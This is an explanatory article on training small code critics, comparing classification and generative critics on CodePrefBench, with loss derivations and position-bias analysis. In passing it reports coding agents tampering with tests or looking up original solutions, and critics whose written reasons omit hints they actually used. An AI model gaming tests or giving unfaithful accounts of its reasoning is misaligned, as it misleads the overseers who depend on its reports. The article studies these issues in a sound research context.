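# Training small code critics: classification or generation, and one merged model or several specialists

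## What is a code critic, and why train a small one?

A code critic is a model that judges the quality of computer programs. Given an instruction and two candidate programs, it picks the better one, though some critics score a single program instead. Developers of language models for programming use critics to choose among the programs a model writes and to provide feedback for training it. Depending on its use, a critic may also be called a reward model, verifier or judge.

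Critics range from under one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, also called weights) to several hundred billion. Small ones, below about 15 billion, need little enough compute to run millions of times. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced CodeFavor, a recipe for training such critics, and applied it to models of 7 to 12 billion parameters.

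### The code preference task

In the task that Liu and colleagues define, the critic receives an instruction, two programs and optionally a criterion, and chooses one of the programs. In one example adapted from their prompts, the instruction asks for a Python function that returns the square root of a number and raises a ValueError if the number is negative. The criterion is that the function should run without bugs.

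```python
# Program A
def square_root(x):
    return math.sqrt(x)

# Program B
import math

def square_root(x):
    return math.sqrt(x)
```

The right verdict is B. Program A uses Python's math library without importing it, so every call fails with a NameError. Program B works and also handles negative numbers, because `math.sqrt` raises the ValueError itself.

Which piece of code is better can depend on the criterion. Another of their examples has two functions that count the words in a text, one with a hand-written loop and one with Python's `Counter`. Both return the same counts, so correctness gives no reason to prefer either, but the `Counter` version is better if the criterion is conciseness.

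Measuring a critic's accuracy requires pairs of programs where the better one is already known. Liu and colleagues collected 1,364 such pairs in a benchmark called CodePrefBench. Running tests settles the 660 pairs on correctness, and counting processor instructions settles the 352 on efficiency. The 207 pairs on security are settled by a static analyser, which scans source code for known dangerous patterns. The other 145 pairs record which of the two programs developers preferred.

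### Pairs, scores and the two uses of a critic

CodeFavor's critics are pairwise, meaning that both programs go into one prompt and the critic picks one. A pointwise critic scores one program at a time, and the user keeps the program with the highest score. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats on prompted models and found pairwise comparison more accurate.

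A pairwise verdict, however, can depend on which program comes first. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) gave critics each pair in both orders and compared the verdicts with developers' real choices. On programming questions from a chat service, the 8-billion-parameter critic Selene 1 Mini agreed with the developer in 63.8% of the cases where its choice stayed the same in both orders, but in only 19.0% of all cases. The two reward models in the study, which return numeric scores, showed no such gap. CodeFavor addresses the problem by training on every pair in both orders.

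*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) points out that pairwise verdicts can also form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Pairwise ranking can also take more judgments. Comparing every pair among five programs takes ten comparisons, while pointwise scoring takes only five scores.

The simpler use of a critic is best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N programs for one problem and the user keeps the one the critic rates highest. A critic can also supply the reward for each program in reinforcement learning, where a model writes several programs per problem and training makes high-reward programs more likely. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used one pointwise critic for both. In selection, the critic performed about as well as methods that write and run tests, with a tenth of the delay.

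Doing one job well doesn't guarantee doing the other. Selection needs only the top choice to be right. A training reward has to order the mediocre programs as well, since early in training those may be all the model produces. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, accordingly measure the two separately, with the share of correct top choices for selection and Kendall's τ for ordering. Leaving ties aside, τ is

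τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of program pairs that the critic puts in the right order and D the number it puts in the wrong order. A perfect ranking scores 1, an uninformative one 0 and a reversed one −1.

### Running tests

The obvious way to judge a program is to run it on inputs whose correct outputs are known. Few methods work better for short, self-contained programs, and nearly every benchmark for critics takes its correctness labels from tests. But tests can't judge code that won't run. A program may need particular hardware or exact library versions, or it may be a fragment of a larger program. Paul and colleagues add that code without outside dependencies is rare in practice, and that test-based training mostly can't cover languages such as Rust, Go and Swift, which compile whole modules at a time.

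This is still the main reason developers want critics that do not execute code. According to Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) in *Dockerless*, testing an AI agent's changes to a real project involves building a separate software environment for each project, resolving its dependencies, finding the relevant tests, and writing scripts to run them and read the results. Automated pipelines can do this for only a limited share of projects. Many private, company-owned or old codebases have no reproducible environment or adequate tests. In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (October 2026) give a similar reason for training a critic of coding agents, though theirs has 30 billion parameters. They note that realistic tasks often lack a ready-made check of success.

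A model can write the missing tests, provided that the code runs. *Scoring Verifiers* (Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) compared this with using a critic. For each problem in two collections of short Python problems, it assembled programs of varying quality and counted how often each method ranked the best one first. At 7 billion parameters, tests from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did better than the critic AceCodeRM-7B on the first collection (71.2% against 68.3%) but worse on the second (60.1% against 70.9%). Tests from the much stronger reasoning model o3-mini beat every critic in the comparison, at 88.2% and 79.9%. So where the code runs and a strong model is available to write tests, those tests are a better check of correctness than a small critic. The case for a small critic is that it costs less and can judge code that tests can't reach.

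It also rests on qualities that tests don't measure. A program can pass every test and still be slow, insecure or unreadable. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes to their code. Their approval rate was about 24 percentage points lower than the pass rate on automated tests, and they would have rejected roughly half of the passing changes. Some rejections were about style and project standards, others about faults that the tests had missed. These figures are adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had already merged. Unlike human contributors, the AI systems had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

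Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that tests from open-source projects can reject valid solutions, because their authors wrote them to check one particular change.

### Asking developers

Human judgement can cover any criterion and needs no working environment, but it is slow and expensive. Liu and colleagues recruited 18 developers, nearly all with more than two years of programming experience, and took the majority vote of three for each pair. Each developer spent 7.8 minutes on a pair on average, for a total of 23.4 minutes of labour per pair. At California's minimum wage that comes to about $6.1, which is surely an underestimate for professional programmers.

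The majority vote scored 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security. The security score is close to the 50% expected from guessing largely because a tie earned half a point and the developers called 73.9% of the security pairs equally secure. Those ties contribute about 37 of the 59.7 points. The remaining 22.7 points come from the 26.1% of pairs on which the developers chose a winner, so they were right on about 87% of those. The same calculation gives roughly 93% for correctness and 78% for efficiency. The developers usually chose a winner on efficiency, but they were wrong more often than on the minority of security pairs where they saw a difference.

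The three annotators also missed details when judging correctness. One instruction asked for a count of lower-case letters that meet a certain condition, and all three overlooked the word "lower-case".

People judge code better when they can watch it run. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which readers often misjudge the correctness of code they haven't executed, and it presents a voting site that runs both programs and displays the results. A critic that only reads code lacks these results, which also help most models. GPT-4o's agreement with the human votes rose from 54.6% to 63.8% when it received them.

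### Prompting a large model

A strong general-purpose model can act as a critic for any language and any criterion without further training. On CodePrefBench, the best such models scored higher on average than the developers did, mainly because of the security pairs.

Mittal and colleagues tested how well 13 critics agreed with real choices that developers made in everyday work while completing code, editing it and asking questions in a chat. In each setting, the best critic was only 6 to 18 percentage points better than chance. Models trained specifically as judges did not reliably beat general ones, so training a critic does not by itself ensure better agreement with developers.

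Large models also make obvious mistakes about code. In the word-counting example above, the expected output in the instruction lists the last word of a sentence ending in "dog." as "dog". Both functions split the text only at spaces, so both return "dog." with the full stop. The 70-billion-parameter model that reviewed the first function declared it correct and suggested only a tidier version. The mistake does no harm here because the criterion was conciseness, but CodeFavor's small critics learned from this model's judgements.

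*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) compares such methods by how well they scale, how much of the user's intent they capture, and how robust they are when a model in training searches for their weak points. It rates tests as scalable and fairly robust but says they capture little of the user's intent. Expert review captures much more and is robust, but doesn't scale. Model judges are rated as scalable and good at capturing intent, but easy to exploit. They seem to capture less intent than this rating implies, because they match developers' real choices poorly. Tests are also less robust than the rating implies, since the same team found coding agents that tampered with the tests or looked up the original solution.

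### Training a small critic

Even verdicts described as "cheap" vary widely in cost, which is a reason to consider small critics. Liu and colleagues estimated the cost of one verdict from several sources, relative to the cost of one from their 12-billion-parameter classification critic. The last column scales up their $6.1 estimate for human labour.

| Source of the verdict | Relative cost | Cost of a million verdicts |
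|---|---|---|
| Three developers | 120,000 | about $6.1 million |
| Llama-3.1-405B, prompted | 1,200 | about $61,000 |
| Llama-3-70B, prompted | 34 | about $1,700 |
| 12B CodeFavor critic | 1 | about $51 |

The small critic matched the average accuracy of Llama-3-70B, the model that produced its training data, at a thirty-fourth of the cost. The small critic has 12 billion parameters, about a sixth as many as Llama-3-70B, which accounts for only part of the saving. Most of the rest probably comes from shorter output, since the large model wrote an assessment before its verdict, while the small one produced a single token (a word or piece of a word). The cost estimates are from 2024, but the ratio should hold for any pair of models with a similar difference in size and output length. The saving is negligible for a few hundred verdicts, but reinforcement learning can require a verdict on every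 program that a model writes during training, and at that scale the difference in cost determines what is affordable.

Zeng and colleagues used a small critic in place of tests. Their 9-billion-parameter critic searches the project's files for evidence before it scores a change. On one set of real software issues, it reached an AUC of 81.0, against 75.9 for the best of four large prompted models. AUC is the chance, in percent, that a random correct change scores above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 50. They then trained a coding agent with the critic's scores as the reward. The agent resolved 62.0% of the issues in a standard benchmark, compared with 62.4% for an otherwise similar agent trained on real test results.

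That is close to a full replacement, but the critic needs a known correct solution to compare against, which a new task won't have, and its training labels came from running tests on some 3,700 issues. CodeFavor's critics similarly depend on a 70-billion-parameter model. Training a small critic means producing compute-heavy verdicts once, then using a model that imitates them with less compute but makes errors.

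Developers make such a critic by fine-tuning an existing language model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples of the task. They can train it to output only a verdict, as one token or one number, or to write out an assessment first. The first kind is a classification critic and the second is a generative critic. A generative critic takes more computation on each call, but it gives reasons that a person can check. The choice also depends on whether generative critics are more accurate than classification critics at this size.

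People training a code critic also have to decide how to use different kinds of training data. CodeFavor had about 20,600 pairs based on code commits (recorded changes to a project) and about 41,600 in which a large model had revised a smaller model's code. One option is to train a single model on everything. Another is to fine-tune a specialist on each kind of data. A specialist is a model trained on only one data source, judging format, criterion or task. The specialists can then be combined into one merged model, in the simplest case by averaging each weight across them. The merged model takes no more compute to run than a single specialist. It is much less clear whether it keeps each specialist's skill, because the averaging step doesn't test how well the merged model judges code.

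## How is a critic trained to classify, and how to write a judgement?

A critic starts from a language model, which reads a text and gives every possible next token a raw score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Of the four common recipes, two turn this model into a classification critic and two turn it into a generative critic.

The square-root pair from the previous section can go through all four. Program A fails on every call because it never imports the math library, while program B works. The criterion is that the function should run without bugs. All probabilities, scores and rewards for this pair are invented.

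### Comparing the probabilities of "A" and "B"

CodeFavor's classification critics use the simplest recipe. The input is a single prompt containing the instruction, both programs and the criterion. The target is one token, the letter of the better program, and training minimises

loss = −log P(correct letter | prompt).

To get a verdict, the user compares the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token and takes the larger. The ratio between the two depends only on the difference between their logits, written z here. If we ignore all other tokens,

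P(B) = σ(z_B − z_A), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the critic gives "A" a logit of 1.2 and "B" a logit of 2.6. The difference is 1.4, so the probability of B is 0.80 and the loss is 0.22.

A critic's accuracy depends a good deal on what goes into the prompt. Two of the critics that Liu and colleagues trained lost 5.1 and 10.3 points of average accuracy when the criterion was left empty. The researchers also strip comments from the programs, since comments written by a language model can make faulty code seem correct. When they put the comments back at test time, the same two critics lost 3.9 and 6.2 points on correctness.

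### Scoring one program at a time

A scalar reward model reads the instruction with only one program and returns a number, the score r. Developers usually build one by replacing the layer that produces the logits with a linear layer that has a single output (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*).

Training still needs pairs. The critic scores both programs separately, and the Bradley-Terry loss compares the results:

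loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The name comes from a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the chance that one item beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. If program A scores 0.7 and program B scores 2.1, the gap is 1.4, so the probability that B beats A is again 0.80 and the loss is 0.22.

The correction from each pair is proportional to 1 − σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). This factor is 0.20 in the example, 0.50 when the two scores are equal, and close to 1 when the critic scores the wrong program much higher. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the critic still gets wrong or barely gets right, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes as implicit hard-example mining.

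Adding 5 to both scores would not change the loss, which depends only on their difference. A score of 2.1 is therefore useful only for ranking a program against others written for the same instruction, not for deciding whether it is acceptable. If the training labels are absolute, developers can instead use cross-entropy loss for pass-or-fail labels and squared error for numerical ratings.

Paul and colleagues add two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss for their code critics:

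loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) − λ log P(chosen program | prompt) + μ (r_chosen + r_rejected)².

The λ term keeps training the model to predict the text of the better program, so that it doesn't lose its knowledge of code while learning to score. The μ term pulls the two scores towards opposite sides of zero, which fixes the scale's otherwise arbitrary zero point. They included it because scalar reward models are poorly calibrated outside their usual range of scores. (The printed formula has a minus sign before the μ term, which would reward extreme scores unless μ were negative, so they probably meant a plus sign.)

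Their critics can judge five criteria because the prompt specifies which one applies. About 65% of the training examples came with one criterion, 20% with a list of all five and 15% with none.

### The logit difference as a margin

The A/B classifier's loss is nearly the same as the Bradley-Terry loss. It is −log σ(d), where d is the correct letter's logit minus the other letter's. The Bradley-Terry loss uses the score gap in place of d.

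Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, derived this connection for a slightly more general case. They used label smoothing, where the training target gives the correct letter a probability of 1 − ε and the other letter ε. The loss is then

−(1 − ε) log σ(d) − ε log σ(−d).

Since log σ(d) − log σ(−d) = d, this simplifies to

−log σ(d) + ε d.

With ε = 0, only the Bradley-Terry part remains. With their setting of ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a probability of 0.9, or a margin of about 2.2, and rises with any greater confidence in the right answer.

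Both kinds of classification critic thus return a margin, which the sigmoid turns into a probability. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats this probability as the critic's confidence and checks how far it falls after adding typos to the input or changing its format. Correct verdicts at 0.51 and 0.99 count equally towards accuracy, but the one at 0.51 is much easier to overturn.

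A scalar critic's margins are always consistent with each other, because it scores each program separately and subtracts one score from the other. If program B beats A by 1.4 and A beats C by 0.6, B must beat C by 2.0, and the order of the programs can't matter. An A/B classifier computes a new margin for every pair and every order, so its margins may be inconsistent. But it sees both programs together, which should help when they differ in a single line.

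### Imitating a teacher's feedback

The third recipe trains a critic to write judgements. It needs a stronger model as a teacher, and CodeFavor uses Llama-3-70B-Instruct. For a code commit, the teacher first explains the change and decides whether it clearly improves the code. About 8% of commits fail this test and are dropped. For the rest, the teacher writes an instruction, a criterion, a clean version of each program, and feedback on why the newer one is better. For the other data source, the teacher explains its own revisions.

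The small critic receives much the same input as before, phrased as an ordinary request. It should first write brief feedback and then finish with a sentence naming the better program. For the square-root pair, the target text could be:

> Program A calls math.sqrt without importing the math module, so every call fails. Program B imports it first. B is better than A on the mentioned criteria.

The loss is the ordinary one for language models, added up over the whole text:

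loss = −Σ log P(next token | prompt, text so far).

Most of this loss has little to do with the verdict. Suppose the target has 40 tokens with an average loss of 0.5, for a total of 20. By the time the critic reaches the letter in the last sentence, it has already named the faulty program in its feedback, so the letter is easy to predict. At a probability of 0.98, the letter contributes 0.02, or a thousandth of the total. The verdict is largely determined by the first words of the feedback, where the critic writes whether A or B lacks the import.

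This also limits what the critic can learn about reasoning. The teacher wrote its feedback with the improved program already identified. In one commit example from Liu and colleagues, the teacher first states that the improved code is better, then gives the reason. A critic that learns to write this way makes its choice before it explains anything.

Some evidence from law suggests that this does harm. *JPO* (2026) describes a model that predicts criminal judgments, trained partly on explanations from a teacher that knew the real outcome. In early experiments, the teacher started from the outcome and argued backwards. Prompting it to reason forward from the facts improved the trained model's sentencing predictions. The model also responded correctly more often when legal experts changed one decisive fact in a case, such as the amount of a drug. Code feedback could suffer from the same problem,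 although a missing import is easier to verify than a legal argument.

### Rewarding correct verdicts

The fourth recipe, reinforcement learning, needs only the right verdict for each training example. The critic writes several judgements, and training makes the ones that reach the right verdict more likely.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained code critics on prompts that each contained a programming problem and two to five programs, exactly one of which passed every test. The critic wrote 16 judgements per prompt, each ending with the letter of the program it chose, in a fixed format. A judgement scored 1 for the correct letter, 0 for a wrong one, and −1 for breaking the format.

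Their algorithm, GRPO, compares each reward R with the other rewards for the same prompt:

advantage = (R − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training makes judgements with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The loss for one judgement, leaving out some safeguards against large changes, is −advantage × Σ log P(next token | prompt, text so far). This is the third recipe's loss multiplied by the advantage and applied to the critic's own text.

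For example, the critic might write four judgements of the square-root pair, of which two end in B, one ends in A, and one never reaches a verdict. Their rewards are 1, 1, 0 and −1, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.83. The advantages are 0.90 for each correct judgement, −0.30 for the wrong one and −1.51 for the unfinished one. If all four were correct, every advantage would be zero and the critic would learn nothing from the pair.

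With only two possible answers, a critic will often be right for a bad reason. Suppose one of the two correct judgements prefers B because "importing the library makes it faster". The reason is nonsense, but the judgement gets the same 0.90 as the one that found the missing import, and the advantage applies to every token in it.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often correct verdicts came with flawed critiques on a general preference dataset. A critique counted as flawed if its arguments did not match those of a human reviewer. Among correct verdicts, the share with flawed critiques was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a critic with 7 billion parameters. On mathematics problems the share was very low, since wrong reasoning rarely leads to the right number. The figures for critics may be somewhat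 too high, because a sound argument that the human reviewer didn't think of also counts as flawed.

One remedy is to make guesses less likely to earn a reward. Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter critic with four reward schemes and tested each on pairs of programs. When the critic answered with a letter, training on lists of two to five programs gave 80.0% accuracy, against 77.2% for training on pairs. When it gave scores from 0 to 10, accuracy was 77.4% with lists and 78.2% with pairs.

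Another approach is to reward the argument as well as the verdict. Wang, Wang and colleagues gave a bonus when a correct verdict came with a critique that matched the human one, which improved accuracy over rewarding the verdict alone. Human critiques are expensive, so they also trained a second model to predict the reward for examples without one. *Judging the Justification* (2026) avoids reference critiques. Its method checks whether a written argument is valid and supports the verdict, then trains the critic to prefer the stronger of two arguments for the same correct verdict.

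Training with the fourth recipe takes a lot of compute. Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained for 781 steps, generating 16 judgements for each of 64 prompts per step. This came to about 800,000 written judgements, each of which could run to thousands of tokens.

### Reading a verdict from text

A classification critic always returns an answer. With a generative critic, software has to find the answer in the text, and sometimes there isn't one.

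Liu and colleagues search the critic's reply for words such as "better" and "neither", then apply patterns to extract the chosen program. If no pattern fits, or the critic calls the programs equally good or bad, they give the reply half a point. They found no misread verdicts in their case studies. They chose not to require a fixed format such as JSON because strict formats may make the judgements worse.

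As with the developers' security score, half points can make up most of the total. Before any critic training, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct scored 52.7% on CodePrefBench's security pairs, and 47.3 of those points were half credit for undecided replies. The model left about 95% of the pairs undecided and was right on practically all the others. When such a model improves sharply after training, much of the gain may come from naming a winner where it previously left the pair undecided.

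Other studies count unreadable replies differently. For example, a critic might give a readable verdict on 90% of pairs and be right on 80% of those. It would score 72% if unreadable replies count as wrong, 77% if they earn half a point, and 80% if the evaluator leaves them out. A classification critic has the same score under all three rules.

This affected a 1.5-billion-parameter critic that Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained on a stored collection of good and bad judgements instead of on its own fresh ones. Only 43% of its replies contained a readable verdict, because it often kept writing without finishing. It did worse than random choice at selecting the best program (21% against 32%), where unreadable replies counted as wrong. Its ranking score looked respectable because unreadable replies counted as ties in that test. Most of their other critics gave readable verdicts more than 90%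 of the time.

When two programs are equally good, the A/B classifier still has to choose one, but a probability near 0.5 shows that the choice was close. Users can treat a pair as tied when the probability is within a set distance of 0.5. Scalar scores are rarely identical, so users can likewise count a small enough difference as a tie. Generative critics can write that two programs are equally good. When they write a score for each program instead, a scale with few steps produces many ties, and Paul and colleagues found that this coarseness hurt such critics on code.

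Getting a probability from a generative critic takes more work. Once the critic has written its argument, the probability of the final letter is usually close to 0 or 1, however uncertain the choice was beforehand. A user can instead sample several complete judgements and count the votes. For example, the critic could generate ten judgements, and eight votes for B would give an estimate of 0.8.

### Position bias

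A critic that reads both programs in one prompt may favour one position. Suppose the A/B classifier above is given the square-root pair in the opposite order, with the working program first. Its margin for the working program falls from 1.4 to 0.4, and the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.60. The average margin is 0.9, and coming second adds 0.5 to it, while coming first subtracts 0.5. The classifier picks the working program in both orders, but if the average margin were 0.3 and the position effect stayed the same, it would pick whichever program came second.

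The direction of position bias varies. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B judged code more accurately when the right answer came second. Jiang and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B judged newly written code better when the correct program came first, but judged repairs better when it came second. A fixed correction for position would therefore not work.

The bias from answer order can be large. In the study by Mittal and colleagues, the accuracy of the judges that write text fell by 8 to 45 points when a verdict counted only if it stayed the same after the answers were swapped. Selene 1 Mini's figures on chat questions imply that it gave a usable, consistent verdict in only about 30% of cases. Its accuracy over all cases was 19.0%, below the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each order.

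Inconsistent verdicts are harder to count when a critic can declare a tie, because it can call two answers equal in one order and pick a winner in the other. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) counts these cases separately from full reversals and from ties that hold in both orders. When its four judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the two summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of their verdicts.

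Judging one answer at a time removes the bias only if the critic returns a number directly. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that when critics choose a score from a list of described options, the order of the options affects their choice. Even for the least biased critic, reordering the options changed the top-ranked answer for 21% to 38% of prompts.

The usual remedy for position bias is to train on every pair in both orders. CodeFavor did this, turning its 62,000 pairs into about 124,000 examples with the right answer in each position equally often. The critic then can't lower its loss by always favouring one position. It may still change its verdict on individual pairs when their order is swapped, but CodeFavor's results don't show how often, because the benchmark presents each pair in only one order.

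A user can remove the remaining effect of order by running the critic twice, once with each program first. Wang, Gan and colleagues score a program by averaging its probability of winning across the two orders, which gives 0.70 for the working square-root program. This doubles the computation, which matters little for a critic that produces one token but considerably for one that writes thousands.

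### Reasons that may not explain the verdict

The main attraction of a generative critic is that people can read its reasons. One of CodePrefBench's tasks is to extend a string to the shortest possible palindrome, and the two candidate programs differ only in the direction of one search. DeepSeek V2.5 rejected the correct program on the grounds that it would cause an index error when a certain variable is 0. A developer can find out that this is false by running the program once. One of CodeFavor's classification critics made the same wrong choice but gave no reason that a developer could check.

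A true argument doesn't prove that the critic relied on it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises experiments in which models used hidden hints to reach an answer and then left the hints out of their reasoning. Reasoning models often did this too. A code critic could likewise pick a program for its tidy formatting and then write about correctness. The critic's reasons are therefore much more useful as claims about the code, which a person or a test can verify, than as an account of how it decided.

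### Three differences in one comparison

Critics trained to classify and critics trained to generate can differ in three ways: whether they output a number, such as a probability, or text; whether they reason before deciding; and whether they learned from a teacher's written feedback or only from the right verdicts.

| Recipe | Output for one pair | Reasoning before the verdict | Teacher's written feedback |
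|---|---|---|---|
| A/B classifier | one token | no | no |
| Scalar reward model | two numbers, no text | no | no |
| Fine-tuned on feedback | dozens of tokens or more | yes, at least in form | yes |
| Reinforcement learning | up to thousands of tokens | yes | not in this step |

The critics in the last entry, trained by Venkatkrishna and colleagues, needed no teacher to explain the code pairs. But most of them started from models that had already learned to reason from the written output of a teacher, the much larger model DeepSeek-R1.

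Each difference could affect accuracy by itself. The output form determines how ties and unreadable replies are counted. Reasoning gives the critic more computation before it gives a verdict. Written feedback contains more information than a letter because it can identify a specific fault, such as a missing import, while the letter "B" only indicates that B is better in some way. A critic might therefore benefit from training on feedback even if it wrote none when judging. One could test this by training a critic to give its verdict before its explanation, so that it learns from the feedback but can't use it to decide.

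Other combinations already exist. The survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues includes GenRM, which writes out its reasoning and then takes the verdict from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", and CLoud, which writes a critique and then produces a score through a separate output layer. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) treats the reasoning as a hidden step inside a Bradley-Terry model, so a critic trained with a Bradley-Terry loss can still write out its reasoning.

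CodeFavor compares two kinds of critic that differ in output format, reasoning and training signal. The classification critics output one token without reasoning and are trained only on answer letters, while the generative critics write text that includes reasons and are trained on feedback from a 70-billion-parameter model. The comparison can show which kind of critic works better, but not which of these differences is responsible. Comparisons with a scalar reward model add a further difference, because that model scores each program separately.

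Papers also use these names differently. Wang, Gan and colleagues call their model in *GRAM* generative because it predicts the next token, although that token is just "A" or "B". In CodeFavor's terms it is a classification critic, so *GRAM*'s results in favour of "generative" reward models don't show whether written reasons help.

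## Which form judged code better in the direct comparison?

CodeFavor's generative critics judged code slightly better on average than its classification critics. Liu and colleagues trained both kinds on the same pairs, starting from the same base models, which gave 16 direct comparisons. The generative critic had the higher average over correctness, efficiency and security in 13 of them. Most of its advantage came from efficiency. The classification critic scored higher on correctness in nine comparisons and tied in one.

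### The training pairs

Each training pair contains a program and an improved version of it. For 20,641 pairs, the improvement came from a code commit. The researchers started with 22,469 openly licensed Python commits, which the teacher, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, filtered and rewrote. It kept one commit that replaced file-format strings such as `'application/pdf'` with named constants, which makes the code easier to maintain. It dropped another as too minor, although that change let a program keep running when an optional package was missing.

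The other 41,595 pairs came from revisions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote a program for each of 50,661 instructions, and the 70B teacher reviewed the drafts. It accepted 17.9% of them, and those produced no training pairs. It revised the rest, and each revision became the better program in its pair.

Neither method runs the programs. A commit at least reflects a developer's decision to keep the newer code, but the label on a revision is only the teacher's opinion, so a weak teacher makes the critic much worse. When Llama-3-8B revised its own drafts, a 12B classification critic trained on the results averaged 68.2%, compared with 75.3% when the 70B model was the teacher. The critic's efficiency score fell from 70.5% with the 70B teacher to 58.8%, below the 69.7% that the base model scored without critic training, while its correctness score hardly changed.

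Using the 70B model for both drafts and revisions gave 73.4%. In both tests where a model reviewed its own drafts, it accepted more of them as good enough. Liu and colleagues link this to language models' tendency to favour their own output.

### The critics

The four base models are Mistral Nemo Instruct (12 billion parameters), Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. All of them date from 2024. The researchers used the data in four ways with each base model:

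- training on the commit pairs alone
- training on the revision pairs alone
- joint training on both
- merging the two specialists by averaging their weights

They trained critics of both forms for each of these, which gives 32 critics and 16 comparisons. The experiment compares classifiers that output a single token with generative critics that write a few sentences of feedback, so its results may not apply to critics that reason for thousands of tokens.

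### The benchmark

The researchers built CodePrefBench's 1,364 pairs from existing collections of tasks.

| Objective | Pairs | Source of the tasks | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 660 | EvalPlus, 542 short Python tasks | running tests |
| Efficiency | 352 | EvalPerf, 121 tasks | counting processor instructions |
| Security | 207 | CyberSecEval, 351 Python vulnerabilities | static analyser |
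| Human preference | 145 | BigCodeBench-Hard and LBPP, 309 tasks | three developers per pair |

Each correctness pair consists of a human-written reference solution and a model's program that failed the tests. For the efficiency pairs, EvalPerf supplies several correct solutions to each task, ordered by speed, and Liu and colleagues paired faster ones with slower ones. For the security pairs, GPT-4o repaired each vulnerable program, and the researchers reran the analyser to confirm the repair.

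GPT-4o also wrote new instructions for the security pairs, because the original ones described the insecure code. One original instruction asked for a "SHA1 hash", which led DeepSeek V2.5 to prefer the program that used this outdated algorithm over a safer one.

For human preference, the researchers sampled eight programs per task from DeepSeek V2 and kept the two whose text differed most. Three developers each chose the one they would rather use. The benchmark includes only the 145 pairs on which their choices didn't conflict.

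Who wrote each program could have affected the scores. In the revision data, the better program is always a large model's rewrite, and in the security pairs it is GPT-4o's repair. But in the correctness pairs, a person wrote the better program and a model wrote the worse one. A critic that had only learned to recognise a large model's style would therefore do well on security and badly on correctness. The trained critics' scores fit this pattern, since most were above 90% on security and none were above 65% on correctness, but Liu and colleagues didn't test whether style contributed.

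The training pairs overlap little with the benchmark. At most 1.7% of the benchmark's better programs closely resemble a better program in the training data. The base models' pretraining data may still include some of the benchmark tasks, since the correctness tasks come from two well-known public collections. Paul and colleagues criticise such test sets as elementary, dated and possibly contaminated.

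### The 16 comparisons

The accuracies below are the published scores averaged over the four base models before training and over the 16 critics of each form. The last column counts wins for generation, wins for classification and ties.

| Objective | Untrained | Classification | Generation | Wins and ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 50.5 | 57.8 | 55.9 | 6–9–1 |
| Efficiency | 70.8 | 71.3 | 75.4 | 14–2–0 |
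| Security | 76.1 | 91.7 | 94.6 | 13–2–1 |
| Average of these three | 65.8 | 73.6 | 75.3 | 13–3–0 |
| Human preference | 61.8 | 62.7 | 64.8 | 11–4–1 |

Both forms improved on the base models overall, but the classification critics learned almost nothing about efficiency. Nine of the 16 were worse at judging it than their base models, compared with only one of the generative critics.

The untrained models had an advantage because they received the generative prompt and wrote an assessment before choosing. They scored about 71%, as did the critics trained on verdict letters, which wrote no assessment. Only the critics that had learned from the teacher's feedback and wrote their own did clearly better.

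The full results for two of the base models follow. In cells with two numbers, the classification critic's score comes first and the generative critic's second.

| Model and training | Correctness | Efficiency | Security | Average | Human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B, untrained | 51.4 | 69.7 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 66.2 |
| Commits | 54.5 / 48.2 | 79.3 / 74.4 | 96.1 / 96.6 | 76.6 / 73.1 | 65.5 / 66.9 |
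| Revisions | 59.8 / 56.8 | 70.5 / 77.0 | 95.7 / 96.6 | 75.3 / 76.8 | 62.1 / 61.4 |
| Joint training | 63.0 / 58.2 | 68.8 / 77.0 | 95.2 / 96.1 | 75.6 / 77.1 | 62.1 / 64.1 |
| Merged | 58.0 / 58.8 | 76.1 / 77.8 | 96.6 / 96.6 | 76.9 / 77.7 | 64.1 / 66.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, untrained | 52.4 | 75.1 | 52.7 | 60.1 | 64.1 |
| Commits | 52.3 / 51.8 | 71.9 / 80.1 | 82.1 / 95.1 | 68.8 / 75.3 | 63.4 / 60.7 |
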